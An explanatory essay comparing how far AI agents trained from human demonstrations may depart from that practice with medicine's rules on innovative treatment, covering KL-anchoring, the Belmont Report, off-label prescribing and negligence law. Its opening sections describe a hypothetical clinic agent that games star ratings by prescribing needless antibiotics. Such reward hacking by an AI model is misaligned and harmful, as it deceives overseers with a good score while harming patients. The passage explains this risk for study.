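# How far AI agents should depart from demonstrated human practice

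## What is gained and lost by holding an agent to what people have done?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. It might steer a robot arm, shop on a website or recommend a drug dose. Developers often build agents from records of people doing the same job. They can then keep the agent close to that human behaviour, or let it try things that people would not normally do. Keeping it close prevents many strange and harmful actions, but also limits how far the agent can improve on the people it learned from. Doctors have debated a similar choice since the 1970s, because departing from normal practice may help a patient more than normal practice could, or may harm them.

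### Basic terms

Suppose a clinic wants an agent to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics to a patient who books a video visit for a bad cough and has acute bronchitis, an inflammation of the airways. Bronchitis is usually viral, and antibiotics do not work on viruses, so the right decision is normally to prescribe none. To make the decision, the agent needs a *policy*, a rule (usually probabilistic) that gives its action in each situation. A crude policy would be "Prescribe an antibiotic in 25% of bronchitis visits."

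The clinic could get a policy from *demonstrations*, records of what a person did in a situation. Here each demonstration pairs a past visit with the clinician's decision. In *imitation learning*, the agent learns to reproduce those decisions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) point out in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that people are often confused about whether an imitator can beat its expert. Designers generally do not intend it to. They aim to copy the expert's behaviour, and the practical benefits are that the expert no longer has to be present and that training is fast.

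In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. It doesn't need demonstrations of good decisions, but someone has to choose the reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Bista (2026), treats the method as a framework for making decisions in sequence when consequences arrive late and information is limited.

The clinic wants patients to recover without needless side effects and without breeding resistant bacteria, but it cannot measure all of that at the end of a ten-minute call. It can measure the patient's star rating, which is a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that only approximates what the designers want. In *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024) looked at about 47,000 rated visits for bronchitis and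 upper respiratory infection, restricted to cases where antibiotics are never indicated. The odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high for visits that ended with an antibiotic as for visits that ended with no prescription. The raw gap is small (97.7% against 92.4%), the researchers question whether it is meaningful, and the study was not randomised. But if the association is even partly causal, an agent that learns only from stars will learn to prescribe antibiotics, since nothing in the score counts against them. Raising the proxy reward in ways that make the true outcome worse is called *reward hacking*.

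One common defence is to train a model to imitate people, then train it further for reward while keeping it close to the original imitator, which is called the *reference policy*. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a chatbot's reference policy encodes fluency, the habit of following instructions and a sense of which responses are reasonable. In the clinic, it would encode how clinicians handle a cough.

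### Measuring the distance

"Near" needs a number, and the usual one is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a single situation, with π the agent's new policy and π_ref the reference policy, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible actions *a*. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero.

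Real prescribing data supply a two-action case. Santiago, Devinney and colleagues (2026), in *Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for acute respiratory illnesses in outpatient settings*, linked insurance claims to pharmacy records in New York City and found that 25.5% of visits for bronchitis or bronchiolitis led to an antibiotic that the diagnosis did not justify. Round that to a reference policy of 25% antibiotic and 75% none. Now suppose training cuts the antibiotic rate to 5%:

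$$0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}+0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}\approx-0.0805+0.2246\approx0.144\ \text{nats}$$

Suppose instead that training on star ratings pushes the rate up to 50%:

$$0.50\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.25}+0.50\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.75}\approx0.3466-0.2027\approx0.144\ \text{nats}$$

The agent incurs the same KL penalty for removing four fifths of the unjustified prescriptions as for doubling them. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, not whether the move helped anybody. Any protection it gives must come from the quality of the reference policy.

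The measure is also not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result for the move to 5% from 0.144 to about 0.225 nats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the version above, the usual one for training chatbots, gives a large penalty when the new policy puts a lot of probability where the reference policy had little. The swapped version penalises the new policy for dropping things the reference policy did often. Under the usual version, giving any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy makes the penalty infinite, which rules that action out. *KL-anchoring* means training for reward while penalising or capping this measure.

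### Safety knowledge that nobody wrote down

The main argument for staying close to human practice is that people's behaviour reflects rules they never stated. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, since the reward depends only on the box. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. A person carrying the box would avoid damaging these things without being given a list. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) also treats such constraints as often implicit and shared across many tasks in the same surroundings, so a learner can try to infer them by watching people do several different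 jobs.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection can make blood pressure collapse, and intensive care doctors give drugs called vasopressors to raise it. Sudden changes in dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) compared the recommendations of a sepsis agent, built with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with what physicians had done. Physicians changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between two time points in 2.45% of cases, while the agent recommended such a change in 21.00%. These are large changes, since a typical dose is only 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The agent also recommended very high doses about three times as often as physicians gave them.

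Fang and colleagues object to the obvious fix, a hard cap on the dose, because patients tolerate different amounts. They instead inferred limits from the physicians' records, including each patient's history, and report that an agent trained under those limits stopped making extreme recommendations altogether. That is impressive but slightly odd, because the physicians sometimes made abrupt changes themselves. Some of those changes may have been mistakes, but others may have been what a crashing patient needed. A policy that never makes them also departs from practice, by being more cautious than the physicians were.

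Some benefits of human examples have less to do with safety than with whether people can use an agent's output. The company DeepSeek trained a language model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of human-style reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this in the next model, the developers began by training it on thousands of examples in a conversational, human style.

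### Habits and errors come along too

The bronchitis figures show a drawback of imitation. An agent that imitates those New York clinicians perfectly will give an unjustified antibiotic to about one bronchitis patient in four. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a known problem in the field, in which flawed experts put errors into the data and the learner repeats them.

Records also show practice only as it was when they were made. Across all the respiratory visits that Santiago and colleagues studied, inappropriate prescribing fell from 6.9% in 2019 to 4.7% in 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. An agent held to the 2019 records would have continued a habit that the clinicians it learned from were giving up.

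There may be no single practice to imitate. *The relationship between antibiotic utilization for respiratory conditions (AXR) and antibiotic prescribing* compares clinicians on how often they gave antibiotics for a sore throat without testing for streptococcus, the bacterium that would justify them. The overall rate was 29.2%, but individual clinicians ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes may each reflect only a few patients, but the spread matters for anybody building a reference policy. If half the clinicians always prescribed and half never did, an imitator that couldn't tell them apart would prescribe to a random half of its patients, which no clinician in the data does.

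### The ceiling

Even a careful expert with no bad habits can demonstrate only what they can do. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this limit a performance "ceiling" because an imitator, however faithful, can be no better than the demonstrations it copies.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, produced an unusually clean example. Their human teachers used a game controller to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube, and the controller moved the arm along only one axis at a time. The 550 demonstrations were therefore competent but slow, one straight segment after another. The arm itself can move along all its axes at once. A policy that imitated the teachers needed 100 seconds per attempt on the real arm. The researchers' own method, trained in simulation and then moved to the same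 hardware, needed 12. (The paper calls this ten times faster; the two figures give a little over eight.)

The method uses demonstrations to teach the agent the goal without making it copy the teachers' movements. It learns to score how close any state is to the finished task, with states near the end of a demonstration scoring high and states near the beginning scoring low. The agent then earns a reward for each step that raises the score. An earlier method of this kind gave a score of zero to every state that no teacher had visited, which discouraged the agent from looking for shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for points along the agent's own path where the score is reliable, which they judge by how much the scoring network's outputs vary when parts of it are randomly switched off. They then fill in the scores between those points.

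In a simple grid world, the teacher could move in four directions and the learner in eight. The demonstrated route took 32 steps, and the best possible route took 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, while every rival method took more than 32. In a maze test, the learner using the new method reached the goal every time, taking only actions unavailable to its teacher. A rival method also took only such actions but succeeded in just 51% of attempts. This suggests that acting unlike the teacher was not enough for reliable success without a good idea of what the teacher was trying to achieve.

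The result is limited in scope. Li and colleagues note that their method needs a clearly defined goal state, such as a lifted cube. Most of medicine has no goal so definite. The learner also explored in simulation, where dropping a cube does no harm, and the main measure was time or number of steps. The gains could also be fragile. With too much pretraining on the demonstrations, the grid-world agent averaged 33.5 steps, worse than its teacher.

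Some tasks are too hard for people to demonstrate reliably. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), operators guided robots through three delicate jobs, including carrying a plate of loose tomatoes without spilling them. They succeeded in 0–10% of attempts, yet they could say at once what had gone wrong, such as the plate tilting too far or the grip shifting too abruptly. The researchers had a coding agent write these failure conditions into software that filters the operator's commands, and revise the software after each session. The operators' success rate rose to 70–90%, and robots that learned from the resulting data succeeded 60–70% of the time with the same filters running. People can evidently know what to avoid in a task they cannot do reliably, which suggests that an agent could depart from demonstrated behaviour and still respect what its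 teachers know about failure.

Software agents can make some improvements on plain imitation by exploring very close to the demonstrations. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes language-model agents that revisit situations from expert records, try alternative actions there and learn from what happens. On WebShop, a simulated online store, this approach did better with one eighth of the demonstrations than plain imitation did with all of them, and on a set of simulated household tasks it needed half. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton go much further. In a passage quoted in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), they argue that AI systems will soon have little left to learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and they want agents to learn mainly from their own experience. However, a mistake in a proof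 or a program is usually easy to detect and undo, while a wrong dose of medicine may be hard to detect and hard to reverse.

### Three meanings of "departure"

A *departure* is an action, or a pattern of actions, that the demonstrators or the profession would not normally take. The term applies to both clinicians and agents. There are three kinds of departure, and a check that catches one kind can miss the others.

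The plainest example is an agent that often takes an action people rarely take, which KL divergence is good at detecting. Suppose clinicians give a certain drug for bronchitis in one visit in a thousand, and the agent starts giving it in half of them. By the formula above, that shift gives a KL divergence of about 2.76 nats, some nineteen times the divergence from doubling the antibiotic rate.

Holding an agent to past practice works much worse in new situations. Suppose a patient takes a medicine that came onto the market after the clinic's records end. The agent may recommend a common cough remedy that is dangerous in combination with that medicine. The reference policy will still produce probabilities for this patient, but they are only a guess, because they aren't based on any clinician's decision about such a case. Staying close to the policy therefore offers little protection. Amodei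 and colleagues warned that learning systems in unfamiliar conditions can perform badly while wrongly assuming that they perform well. They give the example of a cleaning robot that has never seen an office pet and tries to wash it with soap.

An agent can also take a familiar action for a new purpose. Clinicians prescribe antibiotics for bronchitis every day, usually because they believe the patient needs or expects them. An agent might prescribe them because they earn it higher star ratings. Each prescription would look normal, so a reviewer could detect the motive only from the pattern over many visits or from some access to the agent's reasons. The robot arm in the joystick study is nearly the reverse case, since it served its teachers' purpose with movements they could never have made.

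### The medical counterpart

Medicine distinguishes between standard practice, innovative practice and research. *Standard practice* is what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. *Innovative practice* is a significant departure from it that a clinician makes to help an individual patient, not to test a hypothesis. *The Belmont Report*, the American ethics statement of 1979, defines *research* as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. Research normally needs prior approval from an ethics committee, while a clinician who innovates for one patient may not need anyone's approval. A surgeon may therefore be free to change a technique during an operation but need approval to run a trial of the same change.

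Developers of AI agents can measure precisely how far an agent departs from what people have done, but they have few settled rules about what should happen when it does. Medicine has rules and institutions for this, though it mostly relies on judgement to decide how large a departure is. Both fields have to decide how far a person or an agent may go beyond existing practice, and which departures should prompt a record, a second opinion, prior review or a refusal.

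## When may a clinician depart from standard practice without research review?

In the United States, clinicians normally need an ethics committee's approval to depart from standard practice only if they want to test a hypothesis rather than help one patient. A doctor who is only trying to help must still follow other rules, including professional guidance on unproven treatments, drug regulation and negligence law, but few of these require anyone else to approve the treatment before it starts.

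### The Belmont rule

The opening part of *The Belmont Report* sorts medical activities into practice and research, so that ethics committees know which ones to review.

An activity normally counts as practice if it aims to diagnose, prevent or treat illness in particular people, is designed only for the well-being of the individual patient, and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research seeks generalizable knowledge, such as a theory or a statement of how two things relate, and usually follows a written protocol that gives an objective and the steps for reaching it. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) treats the aim of generalizable knowledge as the essential condition, because some research has no formal protocol.

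Suppose a patient has had a cough for a year and no standard treatment has helped, so the doctor tries a drug that regulators have approved only for nerve pain. This departs significantly from standard practice, but under the Belmont rule neither a significant departure nor a new or untested treatment is in itself research. Now suppose the doctor gives the drug to every second patient with a chronic cough and compares the two groups to see whether it works. That is research, even if the doctor also hopes to help all the patients, and an activity with any element of research requires review.

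The report then adds a demand that people often forget. Radically new procedures should become the subject of formal research at an early stage, to find out whether they are safe and effective, and bodies such as medical practice committees are responsible for insisting on it. But the report doesn't explain how new "radically new" is, or how early "early" is, or what should happen at a hospital whose committee never insists. The doctor in the example could give the nerve drug to one coughing patient, then to ten, then to two hundred, each time purely for that patient's sake. At no point would the definitions turn this into research. (Surgeons have since developed innovation committees and a staged framework called IDEAL to deal with this kind of drift.)

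The report's definitions also leave out some departures, arguably the ones that most need a rule. A last-resort treatment with very little chance of working lacks a reasonable expectation of success, so it doesn't clearly qualify as practice. If nobody is testing a hypothesis, it isn't research either.

### Why the line fell there

The wording goes back to Senate hearings on human experimentation that Edward Kennedy chaired between February and July 1973. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, Kennedy opened them by complaining that doctors had almost unlimited freedom in ordinary medical practice, which encouraged them to adopt new drugs and techniques too early. Kennedy asked whether the country could tolerate a system in which the individual physician was "the sole determinant of the safety of an experimental procedure". He wanted research to validate innovations before doctors used them in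 the clinic.

Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, testified about a different problem, a growing trend to label studies as therapy because the existing guidelines on experiments did not cover therapy. When asked which questions would be hardest for a national commission, he named the boundaries between research and therapy. No other witness used the word "boundaries". It then appeared in the 1974 law that created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which wrote the Belmont Report.

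The Commission's first analysis came from Robert Levine, a physician on its staff. In a July 1975 paper, printed in the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix Volume I, The Belmont Report*, Levine began by arguing that the work of health professionals can't be separated cleanly into research and practice, since many activities mix the two. For example, a doctor who sees a patient with a rare disease may order more tests than the patient needs, in order to publish a case report. Levine thought the patient should know which tests are for research and be free to refuse them.

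Levine also noticed that people distinguished research from practice in two ways. Individual doctors went by their own intent, while regulators and peer committees went by whether they had accepted or approved the treatment. These methods can conflict, because a doctor may sincerely believe a treatment is the best available when a panel of colleagues would disagree. Others also can't see a doctor's intent until the doctor states it, usually in a written plan, which most medical care lacks. Levine mentioned computer systems that might one day carry out treatment decisions without "consulting" a physician, but only to ask what ethical and regulatory questions they would raise.

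In an addendum that September, Levine took a much stricter position on innovation than the Belmont Report later did. He defined innovative therapy to include an old treatment used for a new purpose, at a new dose or in a new combination. Since doctors adjust doses all the time, he limited the category to substantive departures. He thought a review board should review these as if they were research, and that doctors should tell the patient that research was part of the intent. On this view, the doctor with the nerve drug would probably have needed approval for the first patient.

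Levine argued that doctors can barely predict an innovation's harms or benefits when they first use it. They get better at predicting them with each use, and improve faster if they work under research conditions. Once a treatment has become customary, testing it gets much harder. He cited a review of drugs that had come onto the American market between 1938 and 1962. The reviewers reported in 1969, and six years later many of the drugs with doubtful evidence were still on sale without the missing proof. He allowed an exception for emergencies. If a patient's life was in danger, no alternative existed and the hospital wasn't equipped to collect data, the doctor could go ahead without consulting a board but should expect to answer for it afterwards.

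At a meeting in February 1976, the Commission abandoned its view that research and practice could not be cleanly separated. A new draft described them as independent activities that may occur together but "do not reside along a continuum". Levine came to accept this view too.

Beauchamp and Saghai explain the change partly by the Commission's job, which was to protect research subjects. This mostly required a clear definition of research, so the Commission could leave practice vague. When commissioners noticed in 1978 that vaccination and blood donation don't serve only the person undergoing the procedure, they dealt with this by adding the words "for the most part" to their definition of practice.

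The other part of the explanation is political. Commissioner Robert Cooke said that giving the Commission authority over medical practice would have "raised such a fuss in Congress and in organized medicine" that the Commission would never have existed. Some members and staff also doubted that research was more dangerous than medical practice. Stephen Toulmin, a staff philosopher, suspected that Congress had assumed it was, and thought that some innovative therapies might be riskier than a well-designed study.

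Early drafts went further and required committees that oversee practice to develop ways of systematically appraising poorly validated techniques already in use. The section lost this requirement as it shrank from four pages to four short paragraphs, although a limited version appeared in a later report on federally supported health services.

Beauchamp was personally involved in this history. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) describes him as a chief architect of the Belmont Report, and he later criticized its dividing line. But his account rests on transcripts and dated drafts, and it supports a fairly modest conclusion. The Commission had no authority over well-meant departures and said little about them. It did not find that they were safe enough to leave alone. So clinicians' freedom under the Belmont rule is weak evidence that such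 freedom works well.

### Unproven treatments under the Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is mostly about research, but its last paragraph covers a doctor who uses an unproven intervention to help an individual patient. Approved options must be inadequate or ineffective, and the patient must be unable to join a clinical trial. Before treatment, the doctor must seek expert advice, weigh the possible risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. The doctor must also record the results, share them when appropriate, and avoid compromising clinical trials. The intervention should then be studied for safety and efficacy.

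The previous version, from 2013, was more permissive. It stated that a physician "may use" an unproven intervention that, in the physician's judgement, offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The drafters removed "may use" because people had relied on those words during the COVID-19 pandemic to justify treatments that research had already shown to be ineffective. The new paragraph describes a situation that sometimes arises and lists the doctor's obligations in it, without granting permission. It adds that nobody may use such treatments to get around the protections for research participants, a concern Katz raised in 1973.

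For the patient with the year-long cough, these conditions would mean trying the approved options first, looking for a trial and asking somebody who knows the drug, but not asking an ethics committee. The duty to follow up with research is broader than Belmont's, since it covers any unproven intervention and not just radically new ones. It is hard for one doctor to fulfil this duty alone, because coughs also stop by themselves and one patient who stops coughing proves very little. Somebody has to gather many such cases or run a trial.

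The declaration states ethical principles but has no courts or inspectors to enforce them. Its force depends on how far national laws, medical regulators and journals adopt it.

### Off-label prescribing

*Off-label* prescribing means using an approved drug for a purpose, dose or group of patients that the approval doesn't cover. It is probably the most common way doctors depart from what regulators have checked, though much of it is now standard practice.

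In 1975, by Levine's account, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regarded the use of an approved drug for an unapproved purpose as research, whatever the doctor intended. Levine saw that this didn't fit medical practice, because doctors had come to regard lidocaine as the drug of choice for some irregular heartbeats, and propranolol for high blood pressure, before the FDA recognised those uses. Most drug labels also warned that nobody had established the drug's safety for children and pregnant women, so most drug treatment of these patients could count as either uncontrolled research or potentially illegal practice.

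American rules are much more relaxed today. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it for another when they judge it medically appropriate for the patient. FDA regulations exempt such prescribing from the requirements for investigational drugs when it is part of ordinary practice. The main restrictions fall on manufacturers, which cannot freely promote unapproved uses. In Britain, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, expects those who prescribe outside a medicine's licence to be satisfied that enough evidence or experience shows it is safe and effective. They also take responsibility for monitoring and follow-up, and should record their reasons when they don't follow common practice.

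So the doctor with the nerve drug could write the prescription in either country without asking a regulator first. The existing approval gives this patient some protection, because earlier trials will have revealed the drug's common side effects and usual doses. But it provides no evidence that the drug relieves coughs, and the side effects may be different in people who are older, younger or sicker than those in the trials. A new operation lacks even this partial check, because no agency approves operations the way the FDA approves drugs.

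### What the negligence courts look for

Courts usually apply negligence law after a patient has suffered harm and sued. Four British cases show how judges treat a doctor who did something unusual.

In *Hunter v Hanley*, a 1955 Scottish case, a needle broke while a doctor was injecting a patient with penicillin. The patient argued that the doctor had used the wrong kind of needle. Lord President Clyde held that a patient who complains of a departure from normal practice must prove that a usual and normal practice exists, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no professional of ordinary skill would have made the same choice if acting with ordinary care. The third requirement matters most, because it means that a departure alone does not show negligence. Clyde thought it would be disastrous for medical progress if it did.

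The English equivalent is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures when doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants, which also had risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if the treatment follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even when other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

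The Bolam test suits a doctor who picks one side of an existing disagreement, but it is hard to apply to a new practice that no body of doctors has yet adopted. A court can instead ask whether responsible doctors would support trying the treatment in the circumstances. That is a looser question, and the answer depends on which experts the court hears.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) then limited how far doctors could rely on experts who supported them. It concerned a two-year-old boy whose breathing failed in hospital after a doctor had not come to see him. The experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who did come would have put a tube into his airway. The House of Lords held that professional support counts only if it has a logical basis, meaning that the experts have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The Lords expected judges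 to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and they found for the health authority. But the principle applies to customary treatment as well as to innovation, so a doctor who shows that colleagues do the same thing could still lose.

In *Simms v Simms* (2002), by contrast, the families went to court before the treatment. Two patients, aged 18 and 16, had variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and could not make their own treatment decisions. Their parents wanted doctors to infuse the drug pentosan polysulphate into their brains. Nobody had tested this on people with the disease, but animal experiments gave some grounds for hope. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss declared the treatment lawful because the disease was certain to kill the patients, no alternative existed, there was some chance of benefit, and the risks were acceptable in that situation. She also held that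 the Bolam test should not hold back medical progress, since doctors who waited for full compliance with it would never have tried penicillin or heart transplants.

The cases give doctors a good deal of room to depart from standard practice, provided their reasons are ones other competent doctors could respect and fit the particular patient's condition and alternatives. A desperate illness justifies a greater departure than a mild one, so the judge's reasoning in *Simms* would give little support to brain infusions for a mild illness. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have also had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives, which for an innovation will often include standard care.

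Negligence law has large gaps as a safeguard, though. A lawsuit generally requires an injured patient who suspects the treatment was to blame and is able to sue. Courts may never see a case about a useless innovation that wastes a patient's time, or about an innovation whose side effects look like the disease.

### The case against the line

The strongest attack on the Belmont distinction has come from advocates of the *learning health care system*, in which staff collect and analyse information as a normal part of caring for patients and use the results to improve that care. In *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, Faden, Kass, Beauchamp and colleagues (2013) argue that such a system is very hard to combine with rules that treat research and practice as separate activities. They also argue that these rules protect some patients too much and others too little.

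A clinic that wants to study which of two common blood pressure drugs works better needs research review, but a surgeon who starts performing an operation of their own design, believing it will help their patients, may not. Yet most people would rather be in the drug study. The clinic's doctors already prescribe both drugs, more or less by habit. Under the proposal, patients would be assigned to one or the other at random, and doctors could change the prescription whenever they liked.

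Overprotecting patients can also harm them. Faden and colleagues describe a programme that prevented bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that intensive care staff place in large veins. The programme had saved thousands of lives, but worries about research oversight almost stopped its expansion. At the time, about 30,000 Americans a year were dying unnecessarily from such infections, and few people were calling for an ethics committee to investigate those deaths.

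It can also be hard to tell whether a project is research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* gives the example of a hospital in which half the nurses work as usual and the other half tick off each item of care on a checklist. The patients receive nothing new, but the hospital is testing a hypothesis with data on their outcomes, which sounds a lot like the Belmont definition of research. *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* adds that projects that aim both to improve care locally and to draw wider lessons have to go to a research ethics board, which can discourage hospitals from making the improvement.

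A hospital can avoid board review by giving up on producing lessons for other hospitals. Faden and colleagues warn that the rules give hospitals an incentive to redesign projects so that they look less like research, even if this makes them less rigorous or keeps the results from spreading. In 1973 Katz worried about researchers who called their experiments therapy. An incentive to run a worse study is perhaps stranger, since patients face much the same risks and other hospitals learn less.

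The critics' point about underprotection is that much ordinary care has never been properly tested. A patient who receives an unproven treatment in ordinary care is in some respects an experimental subject, often without knowing it, and clinicians may learn nothing from the outcome. The critics also dispute the assumption that research is generally riskier than ordinary care. Reviews comparing patients inside and outside clinical trials have mostly found that those in trials do no worse. That evidence is limited, and because it concerns trials as a whole, it doesn't show that any particular experimental treatment is as safe as the standard one.

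Faden and colleagues propose seven obligations to replace the line between research and practice. Four have roots in existing medical and research ethics: to respect patients' rights and dignity, to respect clinicians' judgement, to give each patient optimal care, and to avoid imposing risks and burdens unrelated to that care. The other three are to reduce unjust inequalities in health, to keep learning from clinical work, and, for patients, to contribute to that learning.

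The duty on patients is the most controversial. Some projects could go ahead without patients' express consent if they respected patients' rights and interests in other ways. Beauchamp, Faden and Kass later proposed tying consent to the effect on the patient, Applied Clinical Trials reported. Research that could affect patients badly would still need written consent. If the health system had good ethical safeguards throughout, a comparison of text and email reminders to take medicine might not need it, and neither might a study of two common blood pressure drugs like the one above.

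This framework deals better with overprotection than with underprotection. It applies to "learning activities", which by definition aim specifically to learn how to improve care. The surgeon who devised the operation may have no such aim. The general duty to keep learning would give the surgeon some reason to collect results, and the surgeon would also have a duty to provide optimal care. But neither duty guarantees that anyone else reviews the operation before the first patient has it.

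### The replies

Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, accept much of this. They support learning health systems and want to remove unnecessary regulation, but they don't think this requires giving up the distinction between research and treatment. A regulator could make review lighter for low-risk research while still calling it research. They want to keep the distinction because a doctor's relationship with a patient differs from an investigator's relationship with a subject.

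The review *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* develops the same idea. Pragmatic trials, like the blood pressure study, compare treatments in everyday care. Six of the seven articles in the review that discuss the research–practice distinction reject it, largely because practice can be as risky as research. The reviewers answer that the distinction rests on trust rather than on risk, because a physician owes a patient loyalty, discretion and personal care.

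Levine had made a similar observation in 1975. A patient can ordinarily leave decisions to the doctor, whose aim is the patient's good, but a research subject can almost never do so with confidence, because the investigator also wants new knowledge and may put it first. Both drugs in the blood pressure study may be equally safe, but a patient would be wrong to assume that the doctor chose one for them personally.

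Divided loyalty is a good reason to tell patients that they are in a study. It is a less convincing reason to require full committee review of every study, and it does little to justify exempting innovative practice from review. A surgeon with a new operation may also want something besides the patient's recovery, such as a reputation or referrals. *The Belmont Report and Innovative Clinical Research* (2020) extends the point to ordinary doctors. Many now work for large health systems that measure their performance and standardise their care, so their loyalties are divided even when they are not doing research. The article argues that if divided loyalty justifies oversight, a single system should cover all these activities.

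A more practical reason to keep research as a separate activity is that it exposes fewer people to untested treatments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if doctors tested new treatments only in ordinary care, hundreds or perhaps thousands of people might receive one before anybody had reliable information on whether it was useful or harmful. A trial exposes a small group systematically. This supports the part of the Belmont rule about moving major innovations into research early, which is also the most weakly enforced part.

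Some recent work tries to sort activities by risk instead of by whether they are labelled research or practice. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* starts from the finding that attempts to separate the two reliably have been unsatisfactory. *Learning health care systems* shares this criticism, but warns that moving the whole grey zone between them into a new category called learning health care gives little guidance by itself, because different kinds of learning need different checks.

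Sorting by risk has the advantage of requiring committee review for the new operation but not for the checklist. However, somebody has to estimate the risk in advance. This is fairly easy for a comparison of two familiar drugs. For an innovation, it is hardest before the first patient, when, as Levine argued, doctors are least able to predict what will happen. The person who knows the most about the treatment is also likely to want to use it.

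In the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix Volume II, The Belmont Report*, Donald Campbell and Joe Shelby Cecil suggested a way to handle such self-assessments. They complained of the "monstrous bureaucratic burden" of formally reviewing low-risk studies such as surveys and evaluations of government programmes. They proposed that investigators swear a detailed affidavit that their study endangered nobody's rights, and then begin at once. The review board could later examine and stop any study, and might fully review a random tenth of them. That seems sensible for a survey, where the board can halt the work before much harm occurs. It would be a poor way to supervise the surgeon, because the board could step in only after the first patient had had the operation.

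## What has happened when medicine innovated without formal evaluation?

Doctors have harmed thousands of patients with new treatments that nobody had properly tested, and thousands more with accepted treatments that were just as untested. They have also saved many lives with new treatments that spread on almost no evidence. We can't tell from famous cases how often each of these happens, because people write about disasters and breakthroughs but not about changes that made no difference, such as a new stitch.

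In 2012 Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues pooled 743 randomised trials that compared a new treatment with an established one, and concluded that slightly more than half of new treatments turn out better, though few are much better. In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues went through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146, the practice did no better than an older or simpler alternative, and 138 supported it. Neither sample is representative. The first leaves out ideas too weak to reach a trial, and the journal's editors probably prefer surprising results. Still, a patient who knows only that a treatment is new, or only that it is customary, knows fairly little about whether it works.

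### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy kills bone marrow as well as tumours. Patients need marrow to make blood cells, so this limits the dose. In the 1980s cancer doctors began to exceed this limit in women with breast cancer. They removed some of the patient's own marrow (later, stem cells from her blood), gave a dose several times higher than usual, and then returned the cells.

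Laboratory work suggested that higher doses kill more cancer cells, and tumours shrank markedly in early studies. But these studies had no comparison group. Doctors had also chosen women who were young and fit enough to survive the treatment, often after ordinary chemotherapy had already shrunk the cancer. Such women tend to live longer whatever treatment they receive.

Transplants for breast cancer spread anyway, rising sixfold in a North American registry between 1989 and 1995. Over that period, the share of women who died within 100 days of a transplant fell from 22% to 5%. Only 11% of the women whose cancer had not spread to distant organs joined a national randomised trial, and fewer than 1% of those whose cancer had spread did. Some hospitals treated women under research protocols approved by an ethics committee, but protocols without a comparison group could not show whether transplants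 lengthened life.

Insurers often refused to pay, calling the treatment experimental, and patients sued. In 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to the family of Nelene Fox, whose insurer had denied her coverage. Several states then required insurers to cover transplants. After that, women who wanted a transplant could usually get one, so they had little reason to join a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy. By the time the trials had results, more than 30,000 women had received the treatment.

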